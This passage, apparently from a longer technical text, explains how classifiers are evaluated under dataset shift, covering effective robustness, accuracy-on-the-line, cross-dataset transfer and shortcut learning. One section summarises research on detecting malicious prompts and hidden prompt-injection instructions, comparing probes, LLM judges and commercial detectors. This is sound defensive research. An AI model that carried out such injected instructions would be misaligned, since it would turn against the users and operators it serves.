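where β(x) is the new accuracy that ordinary models with old accuracy x typically reach. To find β, they plot a set of ordinary models with old accuracy on one axis and new accuracy on the other, and fit a straight line. Both axes use the logit scale, on which an accuracy p sits at ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, where a point is harder to gain. The best CIFAR-10 model shows why this is sensible. It lost only 2.9 points on the new pictures, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

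Suppose the fitted line has a slope of 1 and moving to the new data halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% accuracy on the old data has odds of 4 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 2 to 1 on the new data, or 66.7% accuracy. For a model with 90% accuracy, the odds fall from 9 to 4.5, which gives 81.8%. Taori and colleagues motivate their definition with two models, which compare with this invented line as follows.

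| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| Second | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

The first model is far more robust in this sense, but a user who only wants correct answers on the new data should still choose the second. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a technique changes a model's accuracy on the new data. The two measures can have opposite signs. One of their tests scored each model on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Models trained on deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on this test, but such training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50-type networks on those frames by 8.5 points.

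Across 204 ImageNet models, most techniques meant to make models robust left them on or near the line for new datasets. The main exception was training on much more data, which helped only a little and not in every case. A network that had learned 11,000 classes of images gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, while one trained on 300 million images from Google had an effective robustness of −0.23. Cutting ImageNet's training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy on the old and new test sets together, so effective robustness did not change. Researchers later applied the measure to prompted language models in a study of about 350 question-answering models.

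A model that scores higher on one new dataset than its in-dataset score predicts may not do so on another. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to artificial image corruptions, such as blur and noise, was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. To check this directly for language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes correlating the scores on two new datasets after removing the part of each that the in-dataset score predicts. Without that step, the correlation would mostly reflect the tendency of better models to score higher on all datasets.

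### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely such trends hold. They trained more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression to large neural networks, and compared the models' scores on pairs of datasets. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the new scores that a straight line accounts for. R² was 0.997 for a further replication of CIFAR-10, 0.991 for CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but pictures from ImageNet, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

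The bounds in learning theory don't predict this regularity. They can guarantee a predictable new score only when it is close to the old one, but here the new score was often much lower and still predictable.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ, which varies over the test set as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Averaging over the pictures gives

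accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives an expression that is linear in s. The same is true for a second test set with its own μ and σ, so a classifier's score on one set is a linear function of its score on the other when both are on this scale, called the probit scale. It is very similar to the logit scale. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's score drops by the same amount on the probit scale.

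ImageNet comes close to this. Subtracting 0.33 on the probit scale turns old accuracies of 82.9%, 56.5% and 35.1% into 73.2%, 43.4% and 23.8%. The models with those old accuracies scored 72.2%, 44.0% and 24.1% on the new pictures. A single difference in difficulty could therefore produce most of the pattern, though this doesn't prove the account, which Recht and colleagues offer only as an illustration.

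The line relating old scores to new ones has a different slope and height for each pair of datasets, so the old scores alone give the models' likely order on the new dataset but not their scores. *Accuracy on the Line* fits each line with labelled items from the new dataset. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes estimating it from how often pairs of models agree, which requires no labels. Even when a line fits closely over a wide range of scores, models that are nearly tied on the old dataset can change order on the new one. XLNet scored 95.1 on SQuAD and 81.7 on the Amazon reviews, while a variant called XLNet-123 scored 94.9 and 85.7.

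Miller and colleagues also tested models that had never trained on CIFAR-10, the closest these experiments come to prompting. They took ImageNet models, restricted their answers to the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on the original pictures and on a replication. These models' scores formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both sets, but they still did worse on the replication. This suggests that the usual drop comes partly from fitting to the original dataset and partly from harder pictures in the replication. The researchers also tested two versions of CLIP, an image model that can classify pictures from verbal descriptions of the classes. Both were only slightly above the line for models trained on CIFAR-10.

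### Where the line breaks

For some pairs of datasets, accuracy on the old one is a poor predictor of accuracy on the new one. In Camelyon17, models detect breast cancer in tissue images, and the new test images come from a hospital not included in the training set. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the old hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one. The hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph the tissue. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the new scores more predictable, and randomly altering the training images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

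Miller and colleagues partly explain this with a mathematical model in which each class is a round cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and moves them in a random direction. For linear classifiers, the new accuracy on the probit scale is then close to α/γ times the old one. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, 95% becomes about 87.5% and 80% becomes about 72%. The random movement hardly matters, because in so many dimensions it almost never lines up with the direction a classifier uses.

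The result holds only if that direction is unrelated to the classifiers and the clouds keep their shape. Adding ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures changes the shape, and the fit was poor (R² of 0.44). The fit was much better (R² of 0.93) when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

A shortcut breaks the other condition, because the data change in the feature that the classifier relies on. In the earlier example, cue A was right 80% of the time everywhere, while cue B was right 98% of the time in the dataset and 50% elsewhere. A classifier that follows B on a share q of the items and A on the rest scores 80 + 18q per cent in the dataset and 80 − 30q per cent elsewhere. Classifiers with different values of q therefore lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, losing about 1.7 points elsewhere for each point gained in the dataset.

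*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels can have a similar effect. When the training data contain wrong labels and many nuisance features, which have no bearing on the task, accuracy on the original dataset and accuracy on new data can become negatively correlated. This is plausibly because a classifier can fit a wrongly labelled item only by relying on irrelevant details, which does little harm until those details change. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier's error on new data must be large. They add that shortcuts can make matters worse by overshadowing the more complex features that really indicate the class.

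These cases limit the use of benchmarks on which models with higher in-dataset scores also score higher on the new data. A developer can do well on such a benchmark by raising the in-dataset score, whether or not the model uses shortcuts. Testing whether a training method avoids a shortcut requires two datasets, one where relying on the shortcut raises the score and a second where it lowers the score. A replication is poorly suited to this because a faithful copy of the collection procedure tends to reproduce the shortcut. For example, a second set of real articles from the same news agency would have the same datelines.

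## Tests across datasets

Most people who adopt a classifier face a bigger change than a rebuilt test set, because a different team collected their data, from different sources and often with a different definition of a positive. Researchers measure this effect by training classifiers on some existing datasets and testing them on others.

The simplest design is the transfer matrix. A researcher takes several datasets for the same task, trains one classifier on each and tests every classifier on held-out items from all of them. The entry s(i, j) is the score on dataset j of the classifier trained on dataset i, so the diagonal entries s(i, i) are in-dataset scores and the rest are cross-dataset scores. In computer vision, the design goes back to Torralba and Efros, who in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) trained classifiers to find cars and people in one photo collection and tested them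 on others. Scores usually fell sharply. They also trained a classifier to identify which collection a photo came from, and it was right far more often than chance, even though most of the collections were meant to represent the visible world in general. The fake-news comparison by Dell'Oglio and colleagues also uses a transfer matrix.

### Harder data or failed transfer

A classifier may score lower on a second dataset because that dataset is harder for any classifier, or because what it learned on the first doesn't carry over. The matrix helps to separate these causes, since it also contains the score of a classifier trained on the second dataset:

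s(i, i) − s(i, j) = [s(i, i) − s(j, j)] + [s(j, j) − s(i, j)].

The left-hand side is the generalisation gap. The first bracket compares the two in-dataset scores, so it roughly measures how much the datasets differ in difficulty. The second bracket is the transfer loss, or how far the classifier trained on the other dataset falls short of one trained on dataset j.

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built such a matrix for detectors of AI-written text. They used two datasets from 2025 competitions. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction, while COLING is about 25 times larger and takes its human texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. They trained four kinds of classifier on 30 linguistic measures of each text, such as vocabulary variety. When trained on PAN CLEF, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees,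 had an F1 of 96.94 (out of 100) there and 67.23 on COLING. When trained on COLING, it scored 78.53 there and 78.56 on PAN CLEF. Splitting the gaps as above gives the following, in F1 points.

| Classifier | Gap, PAN CLEF to COLING | Transfer loss on COLING | Gap, COLING to PAN CLEF | Transfer loss on PAN CLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 20.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 | 19.3 |
| XGBoost | 29.7 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
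| Random forest | 21.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 15.9 |
| Logistic regression | 19.0 | −1.0 | −7.3 | 12.6 |

Judging by the gaps alone, detectors trained on PAN CLEF transfer badly and those trained on COLING transfer almost perfectly. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest two explanations, which could both be true: COLING is more varied and so produces more robust detectors, or COLING is simply harder. The transfer losses favour the second. The average gap from PAN CLEF to COLING is 22.6 points, but 18.6 of these arise because detectors trained on COLING score low there as well. In the other direction, the gap of about zero hides a transfer loss of 13 to 19 points, since COLING-trained detectors did far worse on PAN CLEF than detectors trained there. (Some of that loss may reflect shortcuts in PAN CLEF that only the home-trained detectors could exploit.)

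Even this reading needs caution, because labeling every text AI-written would earn a high F1 on both datasets. About 63% of the COLING test texts are AI-written, so this would score 77 there. The best detector, a random forest trained on COLING, scored about 80. It missed 139 of 6,280 AI-written texts, but it also flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%. On PAN CLEF, labeling every text AI-written would score about 78, and the COLING-trained detectors scored 78 to 83. Their steady scores could mean that they transfer well or that they flag nearly everything on both datasets. AUC or macro-F1 would have distinguished these two explanations.

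The detector trained on PAN CLEF depended most on the diversity of parts of speech, while the one trained on COLING depended most on the number of paragraphs and on how well the text compresses. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that each detector learned the peculiarities of its own dataset. This is persuasive for the number of paragraphs, because the human texts that the random forest recognised had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it wrongly flagged had a median of one, as did the AI-written texts it caught.

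The evidence on parts of speech is weaker. The researchers measure diversity as the entropy of the distribution of parts of speech, which is higher when a text uses them more evenly. The published average for human texts is 2.3 in PAN CLEF and 12.0 in COLING, but an entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 different parts of speech. If those averages are right, the researchers seem to have computed the feature differently for the two datasets. Every COLING text would then fall far outside the range of a detector that had learned to separate values around 2, and part of the measured loss would come from the change of units.

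Pudasaini and colleagues also tested on a third dataset, Ghostbuster, which they had not used for training. The classifier that scored best on PAN CLEF after training on it averaged an F1 of 64.0 on Ghostbuster, and its COLING counterpart averaged 78.6. Combining all four classifiers trained on each dataset raised the averages to 94.6 for PAN CLEF and 87.1 for COLING, putting PAN CLEF ahead. The paper gives no separate Ghostbuster scores for the other three classifiers, so one of them may have transferred much better than the one that scored best on its own dataset.

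### Changing one condition at a time

PAN CLEF and COLING differ in their topics, their human writers and the models that wrote the AI texts. To separate the effects of such differences, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) generated their own data for *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four sources (scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions) and had seven language models write a counterpart to each, using six styles of prompt. They removed giveaways such as section titles and opening words like "Certainly!". Then they fine-tuned two encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on every combination of source, model and prompt, and tested them with one of the three changed at a time.

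All the detectors were nearly perfect when tested under the same conditions they were trained on. Changing the prompt made little difference, except when the prompt showed the writing model three human texts as examples. Detectors trained or tested on text from that prompt reached only 80% to 89% accuracy. Llama stood out among the writing models because detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on its text. Changing the source lowered accuracy the most. Detectors trained on abstracts had an accuracy as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give 50%, while detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news.

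So a new text source can make a detector nearly useless even when the AI model and the style of prompt stay the same. To find out which features of the text were responsible, Xia and colleagues took 80 linguistic measures and correlated the change in each between training and test data with the detector's accuracy. Across sources, passive voice had the strongest correlation (about 0.3), but no measure remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They infer that the loss probably comes from broad differences between the sources rather than one dominant cue.

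However, the analysis had limited power to find such a cue. With four sources and seven writing models, it had only 112 pairs of training and test conditions for each encoder, compared with 1,008 for the prompts. It also used the signed change in each measure, which changes sign when the training and test data are swapped. If a detector performs worse after any change in the use of the passive, up or down, the two directions partly cancel and the correlation understates the effect.

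### Leaving one dataset out

Few developers would train on one dataset if they had several. Leave-one-dataset-out testing is closer to what they do: train on all the datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each has had its turn. With datasets D₁, …, D_K, the score for dataset i is

LODO_i = Metric(f trained on all D_j with j ≠ i, tested on D_i).

The researcher can average the K scores or pool all the predictions and compute one score from them.

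Two benchmarks from 2021 helped establish designs of this kind. DomainBed holds out one group of images at a time for testing, and carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well on it as methods invented for new domains. WILDS, which includes the Camelyon17 tissue images, fixes in advance which hospitals, regions or users are reserved for testing.

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, applied the design to ten text domains, each from a different existing collection, with AI texts by 30 language models. Their detector, a linear classifier on 284 linguistic features, had an average macro-F1 of 0.903 when trained and tested on the same domain and 0.800 when trained on the other nine. For ROCStories, a collection of short stories, the score fell from 0.931 to 0.698, but for scientific writing it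 rose from 0.913 to 0.925. The detector trained on nine domains had more data than the one trained only on scientific writing, and the additional texts may have helped more than the change of domain hurt. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects both the change of domain and the larger training set.

Leaving out a family of language models instead of a text domain lowered the average macro-F1 from 0.741 to 0.624. The score fell from 0.881 to 0.527 for EleutherAI's models but rose from 0.555 to 0.610 for OpenAI's.

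El Attar and colleagues also tested on four new domains, with AI texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6. Longformer, a fine-tuned neural network, fell from 0.907 on familiar domains and models to 0.703 on the new ones. The linear classifier fell only from 0.832 to 0.811. A simpler detector, which used just three measures of lexical richness, such as how rarely a text repeats words, scored about 0.78 on the familiar data and 0.894 on the new data. Adding the other 281 features raised the score by 5 points on the familiar data but lowered it by 8 on the new data, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would have kept them all.

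### Malicious prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is the most detailed study of this design so far. It tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, meaning inputs that ask a language model for harmful material or try to make it disregard its instructions. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta.

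Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC for Llama was 0.996. Fomin then merged two datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17, and tested on each dataset after training on the others. The AUC of the pooled predictions fell to 0.912. This gap was 8.4 points for Llama and ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models from three families. Cross-validation gave an AUC above 0.99 for all four, so it could not be used to predict which would lose most on left-out datasets.

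Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allows a comparison of accuracy for each dataset.

| Dataset | Other items from it in training | Whole dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

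The two accuracies for a dataset come from different samples of its prompts, and Deepset's test set has only 116, so sampling error could explain small gaps. Gaps of 16 to 25 points are far too large for that.

The score on a left-out dataset also depended heavily on which language model supplied the activations. On InjecAgent, where every item is malicious, the probe detected 98.9% of items with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. Even the cross-dataset scores may be slightly too high, because Fomin chose which layer of each language model to use by its total accuracy on left-out datasets, which gave those datasets some influence on the classifier.

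### Recognising the source

The probes may have relied on signs of which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained another classifier to name each prompt's source dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, ideally with each number corresponding to one concept.

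In this benchmark, a prompt's label can often be predicted from its source, because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts. Based on the published class proportions, a program that always chose the more common label in each prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time. This method doesn't work for a dataset left out of training, because the program has no way to know which label is more common there.

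That a classifier could recognise the source does not prove that it did. To look for signs of this, Fomin compared each feature's weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight when dataset i was left out, and took the lowest ratio:

r_j = min over i of (w_j without dataset i) / w_j.

A feature with r_j near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, while one with a low or negative r_j depends on a particular dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had an r_j below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, falling to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rising to 56% with one of 0.7. Removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because others carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

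Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset and removed them before training. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. If the 16 directions had carried only information about the source, overall accuracy should have stayed the same or improved. Some of them therefore seem to help detect malicious prompts too, so a developer can't delete them all without risking lower accuracy.

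This was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried.

| Remedy | Change with a dataset left out (points) |
|---|---|
| Set the features identified as shortcuts to zero (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |
| Penalise a network if a second network can tell the datasets apart | +0.4 |
| Balance the two classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Give small datasets more weight, by the square root of their size | −0.5 |
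| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in proportion to their size | −1.0 |
| Remove the directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |

None of the remedies came close to eliminating the gap. Fomin tuned them only moderately and found no settings for the second one that both improved accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds, so better versions may exist. In DomainBed's image tests, specialised methods also gained little over ordinary training.

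### A language model as judge

Fomin also had Llama-3.1-8B act as a judge, asking it whether each prompt was safe. The probe uses the same model's activations, so this compares a trained classifier with a prompted model while keeping the language model fixed. The table covers attacks that hide the malicious instruction in other material, such as an email. The test had 10,054 prompts from three datasets of such attacks and three benign datasets.

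| Classifier | Attacks detected | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, plain instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, instruction names this kind of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge, three labelled examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told that it is a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe, datasets left out | 68.2% | 3.4% |

The judge's detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, depending on the wording of its prompt. This is partly because some prompts made the judge more likely to flag any input. With the security analyst prompt, it flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so it barely separated them from the attacks. But naming the kind of attack more than doubled detection and reduced false alarms, so the wording also affected how well the judge distinguished attacks from harmless inputs. The probe's detection rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of the best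 usable prompt, which included three examples, at about the same false alarm rate.

The judge did better on openly harmful requests than on hidden instructions. Fomin compared it with the probe at the same false-alarm rate of 4.4%. The judge with the plain instruction detected 85.8% of openly harmful requests, and the probe detected 67.0%. For hidden instructions, the judge detected 7.1% and the probe 64.9%. An instruction to look for unsafe prompts may suit openly dangerous requests better than innocent-looking emails that contain an extra command. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do as judges.

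Two detectors that companies had already fine-tuned from DeBERTa on their own data did no better. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of benign prompts but only 8% of hidden instructions and no harmful requests. Deepset's flagged almost all attacks, but also 82.4% of benign prompts. Part of the failure of ProtectAI's detector comes from a different labelling rule. The company built it to find prompts that hijack a model's instructions, which an openly harmful request doesn't do, so the company may not have intended it to flag such requests.

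### When base rates differ

How much a classifier's score drops on a new dataset can depend more on the metric than on the classifier. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect facial action units, the small muscle movements psychologists use to describe expressions. They left out each of five datasets in turn and kept the decision threshold at 0.5. Averaged over twelve action units, F1 was 0.19 lower on the left-out dataset than on the training datasets, but AUC was only 0.03 lower.

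Prevalence accounts for much of the difference. Action unit 10, a raised upper lip, occurs in 64.8% of the images in BP4D+ but in 1.1% of those in UNBC, a collection of videos of people in pain. The network's F1 for this action unit was 0.885 when BP4D+ was left out and 0.036 when UNBC was left out. If recall and specificity were both fixed at 90%, the difference in prevalence alone would lower F1 from 0.92 to 0.17. The network scored lower than 0.17 on UNBC, so prevalence may not be the only cause, but most of a loss like this would occur even if recall and specificity were the same on both datasets.

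Hinduja and colleagues also recommend the design because, within a single dataset, the score depends on which people are in the test set. When they repeatedly divided the people in BP4D+ into three groups, the 95% margin for an action unit's F1 averaged ±0.065. They point out that 17 published methods differ by only 0.041 in their average F1 on that dataset, so the order of these methods may be largely luck. This comparison overstates the noise, since an average over twelve action units should vary less than the F1 of a single one. Leaving out a whole dataset still removes this source of chance, because it requires no random division.

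### Flaws in the designs

A test across datasets can't separate the effects of new sources, a new period and a new labelling rule unless researchers generate their own data, as Xia and colleagues did. A gap of 25 points on the Jayavibhav dataset, for example, could come from unfamiliar attacks, a different format or labels that conflict with those in Fomin's other datasets.

Datasets with a single class also make accuracy harder to interpret. Accuracy is recall on a dataset of only malicious prompts, and specificity on a dataset of only benign ones. A program that flagged everything would score 100% on six of Fomin's datasets and 0% on five, so high accuracy on one of these datasets doesn't show that a classifier can separate the classes. Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of classes, so single-class datasets are not the only cause of the gap.

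AUC can't be computed on a dataset with only one class, which is one reason to pool predictions from all the left-out datasets. But a different classifier scores each left-out dataset, and the classifiers' scores may not be on the same scale. Suppose one classifier gives every positive in its left-out dataset 0.9 and every negative 0.6, while another gives 0.4 and 0.1. Each ranks its left-out dataset perfectly. If the datasets are balanced and of equal size, the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because the positives in the second dataset rank below the negatives in the first.

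Pooling datasets can also hide a classifier's failure to separate positives from negatives within each one. If one dataset has 90 positives and 10 negatives, all scored 0.9, and another has 10 positives and 90 negatives, all scored 0.1, the AUC is 0.5 within each dataset but 0.90 when they are pooled. Scores did shift between datasets in Fomin's tests, where the threshold with the best F1 was 0.01 for two datasets and 0.73 for another. The separate AUCs for the six mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, which is more informative to a user than the pooled AUC of 0.912.

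Leaving data out also changes the proportion of positives in what remains. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied this for single items. If a share μ of N items is positive, removing an item with label y (1 or 0) leaves a training set with a share of

(μN − y) / (N − 1).

The share of positives in the training data is slightly lower when the left-out item is positive. Classifiers tend to predict values near the average of their training labels, so they give positives slightly lower scores than negatives. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Austin and colleagues correct this by also removing a random training item with the opposite label, which keeps the share constant. On 49 real datasets, the correction raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81.

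They tested single items and small groups, but leaving out a whole dataset also shifts the class balance of the remaining data, and by much more. When Mosscap, which is entirely malicious, is left out of Fomin's collection, about 41% of the remaining prompts are malicious. When the benign dataset Dolly is left out, about 52% are. This shift could lower the pooled AUC, although Fomin's probe gives the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of the effect. If a study doesn't balance the classes, part of the gap it reports may come from its design.

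Finally, the result depends on which datasets the researcher includes. Two of Fomin's datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of similar harmful requests. When one was left out of training at a time, the probe detected 71.1% of these requests, but when both were left out it detected only 44.6%. The first figure is more relevant to a user whose data resemble one of the training sets, and the second to a user whose data are new. Similarly, BP4D and BP4D+ come from overlapping teams, and the network for action units did comparatively well when only one of them was left out. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact duplicates in another dataset, so some of the left-out datasets were not entirely new to the classifier.

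Fomin's 95% confidence interval for the pooled AUC is narrow, from 0.911 to 0.915, but it accounts only for random variation in which prompts the 17 datasets contain. Accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, so a different set of 17 datasets could easily have changed the average accuracy by several points.

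## Experiments that show what a classifier learned from its dataset

When a classifier scores lower on a new dataset, researchers usually suspect that it learned a shortcut, such as relying on the dateline in the earlier two-cue example. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real use. To attribute the drop to a shortcut, a researcher has to show that the original dataset contains a misleading cue, that the classifier relies on it, and that this reliance lowers the score on the new data. Most experiments establish only one or two of these points.

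### Identifying the source

If two datasets were random samples from one population, no classifier could tell which of them a new item came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tested this on three large image collections: YFCC (photos from Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). Liu and He trained a network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network named the right collection for 84.7% of the test images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty researchers who tried the same task averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse the labelled training images without a time limit.

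As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise which training image belonged to which set, but it did no better than chance on new images. The 84.7% accuracy must therefore reflect real differences between the collections.

These differences could lie in what the images show or in how they were stored and processed. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise, altered the colours or reduced the resolution, and accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%. They concluded that the network used more than traces of processing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that such changes can leave traces of an image's original size. The collections differ in typical image size, and resizing an image to the network's standard 224 × 224 pixels produces faint patterns that depend on its original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave three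 trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. They then shrank every real image to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarged it again to disrupt the patterns. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, though the shrinking also removed some fine detail.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone by sorting the images into three clusters using features from DINOv2, a network trained to produce similar features for different crops of the same image. The clusters matched the collections for only 47% of images, so they concluded that the collections show much the same things. This figure probably understates the difference, because clustering picks out the largest groupings, which may be people and landscapes rather than collections. A linear classifier on the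 same features identified the correct collection for 67% of images, but it may still have used some traces of image size, so neither figure isolates content.

In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) repeated the experiment with text. They took 50,000 human-chatbot conversations from each of seven datasets, deleted giveaways such as name placeholders, and hid the chatbots' replies. A linear probe still identified the dataset from the users' messages 53.3% of the time (chance is 14.3%). For three pairs of datasets, they also selected subsets with the same mix of topics, purposes, kinds of follow-up and lengths. This lowered the probe's accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83% (chance is 50%).

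A classifier trained for another task may not use any of these differences. To see whether the differences are related to performance on such a task, Suh and Chang fine-tuned language models to imitate the users in each dataset. They then measured how much worse each model predicted messages from another dataset than the model trained on that dataset did. Across the 21 pairs of datasets, this gap was larger for pairs that the probe could separate more easily, with a correlation of 0.80 or 0.86 depending on the language model. Part of this correlation may come from one unusual dataset, HH-RLHF, which consists of conversations by paid crowd workers. It appears in six of the 21 pairs, and these have among the largest gaps. Suh and Chang also point out that recruitment, incentives and collection period vary together, so their results don't show which difference matters.

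### Withholding part of the input

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should reveal little about the answer. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses of the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI). The classifier chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied premises, the same kind of classifier was right 52% to 54% of the time, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

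The cues came from how the makers collected the data. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not. Many workers seem to have used the same tricks. "Sleeping" often indicates a contradiction, since it conflicts with almost any activity in the premise. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" indicate that the hypothesis follows. The instructions may have encouraged such words, because their example paired a premise about two dogs in a field with the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors".

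Gururangan and colleagues tested whether classifiers that read both sentences also use these cues. They split the test items into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three classifiers that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They interpret the difference as heavy reliance on the cues. However, the hypothesis-only classifier scores 0% on the hard items by construction, so a classifier that scores 72.7% there must be learning a great deal from the premise. The hard items may also be harder for other reasons, which would account for some of the difference.

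Deleting the easy items from the training data doesn't solve the problem. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in hypotheses with the other two labels, which creates a new shortcut.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. On one, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for classifiers that read both sentences (80.6%). It did no better than the most common label on the other four, but these are the smallest datasets, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so it may have had too few examples to learn the cues. One of the four is SICK, and Gururangan and colleagues report that earlier researchers had already found that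 features such as negation predict its labels. When a partial-input classifier does no better than this baseline, the result is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

The design also works for images. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes an experiment in which Model and Shamir cut a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each picture in several object-recognition datasets. The patches showed no part of the object, but they could still be enough for a program to classify the picture.

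Testing a classifier on a second dataset will not reveal a shortcut that both datasets share. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), language models wrote the hypotheses instead of crowd workers, and classifiers that saw only the hypothesis again did well. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, perhaps because the models' writing contains similar cues. A classifier trained on one of these datasets would therefore score high on another even if it ignored the premise.

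### Items on which the shortcut fails

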